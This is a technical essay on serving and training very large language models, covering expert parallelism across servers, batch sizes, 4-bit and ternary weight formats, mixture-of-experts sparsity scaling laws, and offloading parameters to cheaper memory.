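A reader commenting on Nesov's estimate objected that operators don't have to line up systems one after another. A mixture of experts can spread each layer's experts over many servers that read from memory at the same time, so the reading speed of a single system no longer limits the model.

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes spreading the model's experts over a unit of 320 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, in 40 servers. Each GPU holds one expert per layer, and 64 of the GPUs hold the expert that every token uses or spare copies of busy experts. The dimensions in the report imply that one expert has 44 million parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, one expert in each of 58 layers takes 2.6 GB per GPU, which an H100 could read in less than a millisecond. The whole model takes 671 GB and would fit in two servers, so DeepSeek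 chose this layout for efficiency and not for lack of room.

Nesov accepted that this is possible but doubted that it would work for models too large to fit in a few scale-up systems, which means those above about 400 trillion parameters on the hardware expected in 2028. The accelerators would have to exchange data twice per layer over the slower network between systems, and Nesov thought it unclear whether they could do so without slowing answers or greatly raising the cost per token. Nesov also saw little reason to try, because adding more inactive parameters to a model that already has 30 times as many total as active parameters should improve it only slightly.

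Xu and colleagues provide some support for the doubt that the network is fast enough. They calculate that if each GPU sends 512 tokens to experts elsewhere in a DeepSeek-V3 layer, about 117 MB has to travel out and back. Moving that much data in 0.5 to 1 millisecond requires 117 to 235 GB per second for each GPU. A fast network port provides 100 GB per second, and several GPUs may share it.

But 512 tokens per GPU is a heavy load for generating text. DeepSeek reports that each expert usually handles at most 256 tokens at a time, or about 26 per GPU. At that load, the traffic for all 58 layers would take about 7 milliseconds per pass on the network in DeepSeek's clusters, which runs at 50 GB per second. Erdil's formula for a similar exchange suggests another 8 milliseconds of fixed delays. The total of 15 milliseconds fits within the 37.5 available, so a model like DeepSeek-V3 can be spread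 over 40 servers and still reach Nesov's target. A model three times as wide, with twice as many layers, would send six times as much data per token, which would take about 40 milliseconds on the same network. That is too long, although faster links or overlapping the traffic with other work could reduce it. The objection therefore holds for models of DeepSeek-V3's size, but Nesov's doubt is reasonable for much larger ones.

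Engineers have since made the method work well on several clusters. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek later used a smaller unit of 144 GPUs in 18 servers, with each GPU producing 1,850 tokens per second. The developers of the serving software vLLM report 2,200 tokens per second on each H200. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 per server of eight H100s, or about 2,800 per GPU. These figures are totals across all users, so they show that the method is cheap but not how fast each user gets an answer.

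LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 7,583 tokens per second per GPU in a GB200 rack, 2.7 times the H100 result. The GB200 reads its memory about 2.4 times as fast as the H100, which could account for most of the gain, so keeping the experts together in a single large rack may explain little of it.

The practical difficulties are network congestion and uneven load. The vLLM developers note that some GPUs may sit idle while others process large batches. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) criticises DeepSeek's 320-GPU unit for the congestion that occurs at that scale and proposes a design that needs 32 GPUs, though for a different and smaller model.

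### Why large models need many users

Nesov's ceilings apply to a busy service. With a single user, a sparse model can be much faster. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 271 tokens per second for one conversation on one server of H20s, which are also GPUs for the Chinese market and have 141 GB each. The model's 1.6 trillion parameters are well above the 1.1 trillion ceiling for an H200 server, which has the same amount of memory. The server reaches this speed because it reads only the experts that the one conversation is using.

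More conversations use more experts. If a layer has s times as many experts as each token uses, and the choices are random, a batch of b tokens uses this share of them:

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256 experts, so s is 32. One token uses 3 percent of the experts, 64 tokens use 87 percent, and 256 tokens use practically all of them. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) reports the same 87 percent for a model with this layout and 64 conversations. Once practically all experts are in use, more users add almost nothing to the weights that must be read, because they share the same reads.

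Tokens in a batch can share each read of the weights until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Each second, an H100 can read about 1.65 trillion 16-bit parameters and perform about 10^15 operations. Each parameter needs two operations per token, so the chip can process about 300 tokens in the time it takes to read the weights once. Pope finds that this number has changed little over several generations of GPUs. In a sparse model, only some of the tokens use any given expert, so the batch has to be roughly 300 times the sparsity. Pope assumes a sparsity of 8 for DeepSeek-V3 and gets 2,400 tokens, but the model's actual ratio of total to active parameters is 18, which gives 5,400.

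Below this batch size the cost per token rises steeply, and Pope says that serving users one at a time can cost a thousand times as much as serving them together. Dwarkesh mentions that some coding services charge six times the price for 2.5 times the speed, which Pope attributes mainly to smaller batches. A new batch can start about every 20 milliseconds whether or not it is full, so users don't have to wait for one to fill.

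A model with a sparsity of 30 that fills the half of four Rubin racks' memory set aside for weights has an ideal batch of 9,000 tokens. If each pass processes four guessed tokens per conversation, a batch holds 2,250 conversations. Four racks working in sequence need four such batches, or 9,000 conversations at once. The 41 TB left for caches would give each conversation 4.6 GB, enough for 160,000 tokens at Kimi K3's rate. At 80 tokens per second for each conversation, the racks would produce 720,000 tokens per second. Pope recalls Google reporting hundreds of millions of tokens per second for its Gemini models, so the largest companies could keep hundreds of such installations busy. A company with only 90 conversations at a time would need the same four racks. They would read nearly all the same weights for a hundredth of the output, and each token would cost about 80 times as much.

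## Experiments on storing each parameter in fewer bits

Halving the bits per parameter halves the number of accelerators a model needs, but using too few bits makes its answers worse. Engineers can round the weights of a finished model, train a model to tolerate rounding, or do most of the training arithmetic in low precision. All three methods work at 4 bits with some care. Below 4 bits, the evidence comes from small models and is open to dispute.

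### How to choose a scale factor

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, give the usual rule for choosing the factor that a block of weights shares. The software divides the largest weight in the block, ignoring its sign, by 6, the largest number in FP4. In a block of four weights whose largest is 0.06, the factor is 0.01, and the weights round as follows:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.01 | Stored as | Read back as |
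|---|---|---|---|
| 0.060 | 6.0 | 6 | 0.060 |
| −0.031 | −3.1 | −3 | −0.030 |
| 0.012 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 0.004 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

A single large weight can make the rest of its block inaccurate. If the first weight were 0.6, the factor would rise to 0.1, and the other three weights would come back as −0.05, 0 and 0. Smaller blocks help because a large weight then affects fewer others. MXFP4, an open industry format, has 32 weights per block, twice as many as NVFP4, and takes 4.25 bits per weight, according to *QATFactory* (2026). MXFP4 also allows only powers of two as factors, while NVFP4's factors can be much closer to the ideal. In the original example, the smallest power of two that keeps the largest weight in range is 1/64, which turns 0.004 into 0.0078.

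Engineers can also mix the numbers in a block before rounding. A Hadamard transform replaces them with scaled sums and differences, so 8, 0, 0, 0 becomes 4, 4, 4, 4. The outlier disappears, and applying the transform again restores the original numbers.

### Rounding a finished model

Post-training quantisation takes the least compute of these methods because it needs no further training, but its results vary a lot. *KBBQ* (2026) describes tests on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with both the weights and the activations in 4 bits. Adding a specially designed transform before rounding raised accuracy by 0.5 points for Llama 3 8B in NVFP4, but by 7.1 points for Qwen3 8B in MXFP4. Rounding alone had evidently lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by at least that much.

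Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, studied how the damage depends on the model and its training. They measured it as an increase in loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. From 465 training runs, mostly with 30 to 220 million parameters and up to 26 billion tokens, they derived this formula:

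added loss = C × D^0.51 ÷ N^0.34 × e^(−P/0.59)

Here D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits after rounding, and C a constant. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by about 5.4. Doubling the number of training tokens increases the damage by about 42 percent, while doubling the number of parameters reduces it by about 21 percent. Rounding therefore does more damage to heavily trained models. Kumar and colleagues suggest that each parameter in such models holds more information, so rounding destroys more of it. In their smallest models, extra training eventually made the rounded version worse.

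Kumar and colleagues tested only dense models, so it is unclear how their results apply to mixtures of experts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion training tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That is 21 tokens per parameter, which is low, but about 670 per active parameter, which is high. Applying the formula to this model requires knowing which ratio to use.

### Training a model to tolerate rounding

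Quantisation-aware training uses the high-precision master copy of the weights that ordinary training already keeps. At each step the computer makes a version of this copy rounded to 4 bits, processes the text with the rounded weights, and works out how to adjust them. It then applies the adjustments to the master copy as if no rounding had happened. Over many steps, the master weights move to values that still work well after rounding. The developer releases only the rounded weights.

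DeepSeek adapted the experts of DeepSeek-V4 to 4-bit weights after the main training run. The software rounds 32-bit master weights to MXFP4, a 4-bit format, and then converts them to FP8 for the arithmetic. The conversion to FP8 loses no information because FP8 has enough exponent bits to absorb the differences between neighbouring scale factors, so DeepSeek could keep using its existing 8-bit training software. When the model generates text for reinforcement learning, it uses the real 4-bit weights, as it does when serving users.

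Other developers also store mainly the experts in 4 bits. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stores its experts in MXFP4, and Kimi K2 Thinking stores them in INT4 after quantisation-aware training. Neither model converts its attention layers, router, or input and output layers to 4 bits. Kimi K2 Thinking builds on Kimi K2, which was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025).

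Kimi K3 uses MXFP4 weights with 8-bit activations, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. SemiAnalysis reports that the model's quantisation-aware training began at supervised fine-tuning, an early stage after pretraining. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) lists MXFP4 experts in the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash too.

Keeping the sensitive parts at higher precision takes little extra memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 average slightly more bits per parameter than MXFP4, so only a few percent of their parameters can be in larger formats.

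These releases are good evidence that 4-bit storage works at up to 2.8 trillion parameters, since the developers were willing to offer the resulting models to users. A release alone does not show how much the rounding reduced quality, because measuring that requires a comparison with an otherwise identical model without the rounding.

### Training in 4 bits from the start

Low-precision training also rounds the activations and gradients, so that the chips can multiply 4-bit numbers directly. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, says this arithmetic runs four times as fast as BF16 on the GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300. The method saves time but hardly any memory during training, because NVIDIA's recipe keeps the master weights, gradients and optimiser state in 32 bits. With Adam, these take the usual 16 bytes per parameter.

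Gradients need stochastic rounding. If the software always rounded to the nearest FP4 number, a scaled gradient of 0.1 would become 0, and many small adjustments would be lost. Stochastic rounding turns 0.1 into 0.5 one time in five and into 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.1.

NVIDIA tested its recipe on a 12-billion-parameter model. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) cover its later, larger models. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compares several recipes on medium-sized models. Wang and colleagues at AMD trained a model with the design of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in MXFP4. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) describes a run that also used 4-bit numbers in the optimiser and in attention.

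| Experiment | Parameters | Training tokens | Compared with | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 billion, mixture of experts | 2 billion | BF16 | 0.2% |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | BF16 | 0.8% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, mixture of experts | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |
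| *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* | 8 billion active, mixture of experts | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.6% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | just over 1.5% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, mixture of experts | 20 trillion | short BF16 stretches | under 0.4% |

These differences are small. In the *Full-Stack FP4* run, the loss rose from 2.267 to 2.286, so the typical probability given to the correct token fell from 10.4 to 10.2 percent. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62 for its 8-bit counterpart. It did worse on programming, scoring 56.7 compared with 59.5, but NVIDIA suspects this gap is partly noise.

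NVIDIA tested the finished 12-billion-parameter model in BF16. The scores therefore show that 4-bit arithmetic can produce a good model, but they do not measure how well it performs when its weights are stored in 4 bits each.

None of the larger runs used 4 bits everywhere. NVIDIA kept 16 percent of the 12-billion-parameter model's linear layers (its large weight matrices) in BF16, because training failed when all of them were in FP4. Agrusa and colleagues had the same problem with a newer recipe. Their 8-billion-parameter model trained normally in 4 bits for about 300 billion tokens, then its loss began to climb. They also found that the ranking of recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better early on. By that standard, the table's runs of 2 and 64 billion tokens were too short to support firm conclusions.

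Wang and colleagues give another reason to distrust quick tests. Several techniques made individual 4-bit operations more accurate but did not improve the trained model. With a fix for weights that kept flipping between two neighbouring FP4 values, the 4-bit model needed 5 percent more training steps than the BF16 model to reach the target loss, down from 20 percent without the fix. The experiment simulated 4-bit arithmetic on older chips, so it did not measure any gain in speed.

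### The 550-billion-parameter run

For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest model in the table, NVIDIA estimated the effect of 4-bit training without training a full BF16 version. Its engineers copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, trained each copy in BF16 for another 74 billion tokens, and compared it with the main 4-bit run. The gap was under 0.4 percent on average. The true gap could be larger, because a model already trained on trillions of tokens in 4 bits may not recover everything it would have learned in BF16.

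The gap for the last copy fell to 0.03 percent, but this probably isn't a success. The training run had become unstable by then, so the loss of both versions was rising.

This was the second such failure. The first came at about 8 trillion tokens, after the engineers had started summing the output layer's gradients in 16 bits instead of 32. Reversing that change fixed it. They never found the cause of the second failure, at about 16 trillion tokens. Since the BF16 copy failed too, the 4-bit arithmetic at that moment did not cause the failure, although damage from earlier 4-bit training remains possible. The engineers went back to 15 trillion tokens, began lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) early, and ended training at 20 trillion.

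DeepSeek also had trouble with sudden jumps in loss while training DeepSeek-V4 with its 8-bit software, so instability in large models is not unique to 4-bit training.

### What each bit is worth

Kumar and colleagues also trained models in low precision, and they expressed the harm as a loss of effective parameters. If only the weights are in low precision, their formula is

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/2.67))

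The next table applies it to 1 TB of memory, leaving out scale factors and a small offset in the fitted exponent.

| Bits per weight | Parameters in 1 TB | Value of each | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 trillion | 99.8% | 0.50 trillion |
| 8 | 1 trillion | 95% | 0.95 trillion |
| 4 | 2 trillion | 78% | 1.55 trillion |
| 3 | 2.7 trillion | 67% | 1.80 trillion |
| 2 | 4 trillion | 53% | 2.11 trillion |

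Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 triples the effective size of the model that fits in a given memory. Going from 4 bits to 2 adds only about another third and requires the accelerators to process twice as many parameters. The 2-bit row is an extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at 3 bits.

When Kumar and colleagues also used low precision for the activations and the attention computation, they found that 7 to 8 bits made the best use of a given amount of computation. They warned that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large. They stressed that their constants depended on their set-up and that better methods could close much of the gap.

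Later work supports that caution. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the 2024 formula deviates considerably from measured results for floating-point formats, especially at low precision. Its own formula treats exponent bits, digit bits and block size separately. This formula also implies that, at low precision, training on more than a certain amount of text makes a model worse. Larger models and smaller blocks raise this limit.

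NVIDIA's results show that 4-bit training can work much better than the 2024 paper suggested, but they don't settle which precision is best. The 4-bit and 8-bit models had the same size and training text, so the 4-bit run needed less computing time. An exact test would be to use the saved time for a larger model or more text and see whether that lowers the loss by more than the 1.5 percent that rounding added.

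### Ternary weights

A weight with P bits can take at most 2^P different values, which limits the information it can hold. A developer can therefore make the saving from 16 bits to about 4 only once. A 4-bit model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times the memory, and even an ideal 1-bit format would reduce memory by only another factor of four.

The best-known attempts to use even fewer bits rely on ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or 1. Three possible values correspond to 1.58 bits, which gave BitNet b1.58, a 2024 design, its name. Kaushal, Vaidhya and colleagues (2024) made a more systematic comparison in *Spectra*. They trained ternary and 16-bit models of nine sizes, from 99 million to 3.9 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens. They also rounded the finished 16-bit models to 3, 4, 6 and 8 bits. Their 1.1-billion-parameter ternary model did better on common-sense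 and reasoning tests than BitNet's 1.3-billion-parameter model.

The largest ternary model matched the 16-bit model of the same size on common-sense and knowledge tests while using 5.9 times less memory. The saving would have been about tenfold if the input and output layers had not stayed in 16 bits. The ternary model also beat a version of the 16-bit model rounded to 4 bits, but that was a weak baseline by current standards because the model had not been trained to prepare it for rounding.

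On loss, the ternary model did much worse. It only matched a 16-bit model with 1.1 billion parameters, which takes 1.7 times as much memory as the ternary one. Kaushal and colleagues fitted these curves, where N is the number of parameters:

16-bit loss = 159 ÷ N^0.26 + 1.67

ternary loss = 185 ÷ N^0.26 + 1.76

They conclude that ternary and 16-bit models converge as they grow, but the formulas imply that the gap levels off at 0.09, or about 5 percent. On these curves, a 16-bit model with about 3 trillion parameters would match a ternary model of unlimited size. That figure extends the curves to models almost 800 times larger than any in the experiment, with no more training text, so it is not a forecast. But it means that equal test scores at 3.9 billion parameters are weak evidence for equal quality at a trillion.

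The 16-bit curve also allows a rough comparison with 4-bit training. If 4-bit weights raise the loss of a 3.9-billion-parameter model by 1 percent, which is typical of the runs described earlier, the model would match the loss of a 16-bit model with 3.3 billion parameters. It would need about 2.5 times less memory than that model, even with its input and output layers in 16 bits. For the same loss, 4-bit weights would save more memory than ternary weights, which save a factor of 1.7.

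The choice between them depends on which measure matters more. Kaushal and colleagues found the ternary model weaker mainly on web text resembling its training data, which they take as a sign that it memorises less. That could be a serious drawback in a model that people consult for obscure facts, but the ternary model's scores on knowledge tests did not suffer. Kaushal and colleagues contrast this result with earlier work by others, which found that rounding finished models to 4 bits reduced the knowledge stored per parameter by about 65 percent.

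### Models far larger than those tested

The evidence on whether 4-bit training gets easier or harder with size is mixed. In NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 tests, the gap between 4-bit and BF16 training was smaller for a model with 8 billion active parameters than for one with 3 billion. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar trend in mixture-of-experts models with 10 to 324 million parameters, although the fitted gap does not disappear. In the same paper, a model with 124 billion parameters still had a measurable gap.

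NVIDIA's engineers believe that larger models have more outliers, the values that 4-bit formats handle worst. DeepSeek traced the jumps in loss during its training to outliers in the expert layers. Such a failure may appear only after trillions of tokens, so a small or short experiment would miss it.

A model with a quadrillion parameters would be about 8,000 times the size of the 124-billion-parameter one. Direct comparisons near that size are unlikely, because training an equivalent model entirely in BF16 would cost at least as much as training the model itself. There is also little theory to rely on instead. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) calls the current understanding of low-precision scaling "predominantly empirical", and its own analysis covers a far simpler kind of model. The 4-bit accelerator counts are therefore well supported up to a few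 trillion parameters, but beyond that they depend on the assumption that no new problems appear at larger sizes.

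## Experiments on using few parameters at a time and storing the rest in cheaper memory

Lower precision makes each parameter cheaper to store. A mixture of experts instead trades extra memory for less computation per token.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from DeepSeek and Peking University, compares a dense model with 4.1 billion parameters to a mixture of experts with 26.7 billion, both trained on the same 262 billion tokens. Each model uses 3.8 billion parameters per token. The mixture of experts scored 57.4 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 48.6 for the dense model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 58.4 compared with 35.5. However, the mixture of experts needs 6.5 times as much memory for its weights.

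### How much computation sparsity saves

Nesov's projections of model size assume that a model with 8x sparsity performs as well as a dense model trained with three times as much computation, and that with 30x sparsity the advantage is six times. Nesov read these numbers off the graphs in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025); the paper's text does not state them.

Abnar and colleagues, mostly at Apple, trained models in which 0 to 98 percent of the experts were inactive for any one token. They used training budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 operations. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so under a fixed budget, a model with more active parameters trains on less text. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones, but they had fewer active parameters and were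 trained on more text.

Their fitted formula, slightly simplified, is

loss = 16,600 ÷ N^0.60 + 5,460 ÷ D^0.40 + 0.46 × a^0.17 + 17.3 ÷ (a × N)^0.16 + 0.94

where N is the total number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and a the share of experts that are active. The formula allows a check on Nesov's reading. The best dense model for 10^21 operations has a loss of about 2.27. A model with one expert in eight active reaches that loss with about 4.5 times less computation, and one with one in thirty active needs about 8 times less. The second number is shakier, because the formula predicted the results at 98 percent inactive, which the fit had left out, much less well than the rest.

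In the Ant Group study *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They too found that loss kept falling as they cut the share of experts they activated to as little as 0.8 percent. The table shows how many times more computation a dense model needs to match a sparse one.

| Estimate | 8x sparsity | About 30x sparsity |
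|---|---|---|
| Nesov's reading of the graphs | 3 | 6 |
| Formula of Abnar and colleagues, up to 10^21 operations | 4.5 | 8 |
| Formula of Tian and colleagues, at 10^22 operations | 3 | 7 |

Nesov's numbers are therefore reasonable and perhaps a little low. Returns diminish in all three rows, since going from 8x to 30x takes almost four times the memory but only about doubles the gain.

Tian and colleagues tested their prediction on a larger run. A sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters after both trained on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model used a seventh of the computation and 2.9 times as much memory.

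Tian and colleagues found that the advantage of sparse models grows with the training budget, but Abnar and colleagues found no significant change in the effect of sparsity as the budget grew. The largest companies' training budgets are at least ten thousand times those in most of these experiments, so even slow growth in the advantage would add up to a large difference.

Sparse models also need more training text per active parameter than dense models do. Nesov takes 40 tokens per parameter as the best ratio for a large dense model, 120 per active parameter at 8x sparsity, and 240 at 30x. The formula from Abnar and colleagues implies a much smaller increase, roughly a doubling at 30x. The fits by Tian and colleagues give an increase of 2.8 times at a sparsity of about 13x and a compute budget of 10^21 operations, and the increase grows with the budget. The best ratio clearly rises with sparsity,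 but the increase at 30x could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold.

### A comparison at the same computation per token

Suppose a company can afford the computation for a dense model with one trillion parameters. It could instead build a sparse model with one trillion active parameters and 30 trillion in total. Tian and colleagues point out that, with the same training text, the gain from sparsity is the ratio of computation per token. If the gain is sixfold, the sparse model should match a dense model with 6 trillion parameters. The table assumes 4.5 bits per parameter for serving, 16 bytes for training, a usable share of 0.8 and Nesov's 240 trillion tokens.

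| | Dense, 1 trillion | Sparse, 30 trillion | Dense, 6 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 6 trillion |
| Weights | 0.56 TB | 16.9 TB | 3.4 TB |
| Rubin GPUs to hold the weights | 3 | 74 | 15 |
| Training state | 16 TB | 480 TB | 96 TB |
| Operations to train | 1.4 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 8.6 × 10^27 |

The sparse model needs 30 times the memory of the small dense model for a sixfold gain. A dense model of equal quality is a more useful comparison. It needs a fifth of the sparse model's memory but six times the computation, both in training and for every token it serves. The sparse model is the better choice for a busy service, where thousands of conversations share the cost of the memory, but the dense model may well be cheaper for a service with few users.

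The estimate extrapolates by a factor of a thousand from results on models with at most 28 billion parameters. The equivalent dense model would have 8 trillion parameters with the larger gain of 8x, but only 3 trillion with the 3x gain that Nesov assumes for 8x sparsity.

A developer limited mainly by memory must instead decide how many of a fixed total number of parameters each token should use. A model that uses a fifth of its parameters per token can train on five times as much text with the same computation as one that uses them all. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, ran over 280 experiments with models of up to 5 billion parameters and concluded that sparse models can make better use of memory than dense ones. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) reports that a well-designed sparse model can outperform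 a dense one even without extra text, by training on the same text more than once.

But Abnar and colleagues found that for a fixed total size, the best sparsity falls as the training budget grows. In their experiments, models with fewer than about 500 million parameters usually did best with no sparsity. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), a Tencent study with 446 experiments, finds that the best share of active parameters shrinks as the total grows. So a company with a lot of computation and little memory should build a denser model than one in the opposite position.

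### When sparsity stops paying

The most serious limit for very large models is probably the supply of text. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained each model on a fixed number of tokens but drew them from ever smaller collections, so the text was repeated more often. The performance of dense models with 80 million parameters began to decline at about eight repetitions. For sparse models with the same number of active parameters, the decline began at four, and at 32 they performed worse than the dense ones. The pattern was similar for web pages, code, scientific papers and encyclopaedia articles, and in models with up to 8.5 billion parameters.

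Jha and colleagues suggest that the router is part of the cause. Its choices settle early in training, so each expert keeps receiving the same small part of the text and memorises it. Strong dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, disrupts this. With enough dropout, sparse models beat dense ones even after more than 64 repetitions, but no technique made repeated text as good as new text.

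In the comparison above, the 30-trillion-parameter model needs 240 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion, so a dataset of that size would have to be repeated about seven times. In the experiments, sparse models trained on that many repetitions lost some quality but still outperformed dense models with the same number of active parameters. The gain would probably be less than sixfold, and since sparser models lost more quality, 30x sparsity might no longer be the best choice.

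Dense models also do better when the training budget is very small. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that sparse models with 20 million active parameters performed worse than dense ones after 400 million tokens but better after 2 billion. Extra experts apparently help only once the model has trained on enough text.

The studies so far count operations, but companies pay for hours on real machines, and sparse models use those hours less efficiently. In the Amazon paper *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) combined a loss formula from about 150 training runs with a model of how fast a cluster of NVIDIA B200s trains each design. When they counted only operations, the highest sparsity they tested was always best. But on 512 GPUs, the sparsest designs took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the least sparse, partly because of traffic between experts.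 Once they included this slowdown, the best designs had 91.5 to 96.3 percent of their parameters inactive, or a sparsity of 12x to 27x.

Kimi K3, at 27x, is at the upper end of this range. The range is specific to Amazon's software and to servers that link eight GPUs each. The best sparsity would probably be higher on machines that closely link 72 GPUs, because more of the experts' traffic could stay on fast links. Four real training runs, with up to 250 billion total parameters, ranked in the predicted order of speed, but four are too few to locate the best sparsity.

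Loss may also slightly overstate how capable sparse models are. Abnar and colleagues found that at equal loss, sparser models did worse on reading comprehension, possibly because they use less computation per token. Longer written-out reasoning might make up for this. In a test on GSM8K, one sparse model gained more from longer answers than would be expected of dense models with a similar number of active parameters. However, longer answers also use up some of the computation that sparsity saves.

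### Keeping parameters outside the accelerator

A sparse model doesn't use most of its parameters for any given token, so offloading them to cheaper memory is appealing. Engineers first used offloading at large scale for training.

Training suits offloading because it goes through the layers in a fixed order, first forwards and then backwards. While the GPU works on one layer, the software can already copy in the next layer's weights. During the backward pass, it also copies the gradients out. Twelve of the 16 bytes of training state per parameter are for the optimiser, which needs them only once per step, so they can be kept outside GPU memory most of the time. *ZeRO-Infinity* (Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues, 2021) described a system that spreads the training state over GPU memory, ordinary server memory and flash drives. It reported that the GPU clusters of the time had enough storage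 for models with tens or even hundreds of trillions of parameters, though nobody trained a useful model of that size.

The bandwidth this needs depends on how many times the GPU uses a weight before replacing it. Over a link of 100 GB per second, a 16-bit weight takes 0.02 nanoseconds to arrive. An H100 can perform about 20,000 operations in that time, and a weight needs two operations per token in the forward pass. The link is therefore fast enough if the GPU uses each weight for at least 10,000 tokens before replacing it. Large training runs process millions of tokens per step, so this is feasible for a dense model. If an expert receives only one token in 30, the model must process 300,000 tokens each time the GPU loads that expert, which is harder but still possible.

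In 2023, Isaev and colleagues simulated training large models on GPUs with slower memory in addition to HBM. Their program estimates training speed from a description of the model, the hardware and how the software splits the work, and they used it to search billions of combinations. With 80 GiB of HBM and 512 GiB of slower memory per GPU, training stayed efficient up to 11 trillion parameters. (A GiB is about 7 percent more than a GB, and a TiB about 10 percent more than a TB.) A model with 128 trillion parameters needed 120 GiB of HBM and 2 TiB of slower memory per GPU. With that much memory, the simulated cluster of 4,096 GPUs used more than 75 percent of its arithmetic capacity. Their summary gives a lower requirement for a hundred-trillion-parameter model, up to 1 TiB of slower memory per GPU with a bandwidth of 100 GB per second in each direction.

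At 20 bytes per parameter, the training state of the 128-trillion-parameter model takes 2,560 TB, almost five times the cluster's HBM. In the simulation, slower memory removes this capacity limit with almost no loss of utilisation, but nobody built the machine or trained the model. Even at high utilisation, training a dense model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter would keep 4,096 H100s busy for about 20,000 years.

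Slow memory limits serving much more, because serving generates only a few tokens per conversation each time it reads the weights. A Rubin rack can have 54 TB of ordinary memory, enough for 96 trillion parameters at 4.5 bits each. Its 36 links between processors and GPU pairs carry 1.8 TB per second each, so delivering all of those parameters takes at least 0.8 seconds. A busy service uses nearly all the experts in each pass, so even with three tokens per pass, each user would get fewer than four tokens per second.

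Serving a single conversation requires moving far less data. In DeepSeek-V3, eight experts in one layer take about 350 MB at 8 bits per parameter, which a 1.8 TB per second link delivers in 0.2 milliseconds. But the router chooses experts separately at each layer, so the software can fetch them ahead of time only by predicting the router's choices. Without a good prediction, the GPU waits at each of the 58 expert layers, for a total of about 11 milliseconds per token.

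### Parameters that the model looks up

Cheng and colleagues designed Engram, a component that avoids this wait. It is a very large lookup table of learned numbers. For each token, the software takes the last two and the last three tokens of the text and uses a fixed formula to convert each sequence into row numbers. It then fetches those rows, and the model weights them according to the context. The rows tend to get the most weight at the end of familiar names and phrases, such as "Alexander the Great".

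The row numbers depend only on the text, so the software can compute them before the model starts on the token. It can then fetch the rows from ordinary memory while the GPU computes the first layers. The amount of data fetched depends on how many rows each token uses, not on the size of the table, so a table ten times as large needs no more bandwidth. Reading an expert, by contrast, means moving tens of millions of parameters.

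To measure the slowdown, Cheng and colleagues added a table with 100 billion parameters to two small dense models running on an H800. They kept the whole table in the server's ordinary memory.

| Model | Tokens per second without the table | With the table | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 4 billion parameters | 9,032 | 8,858 | 1.9% |
| Dense, 8 billion parameters | 6,316 | 6,140 | 2.8% |

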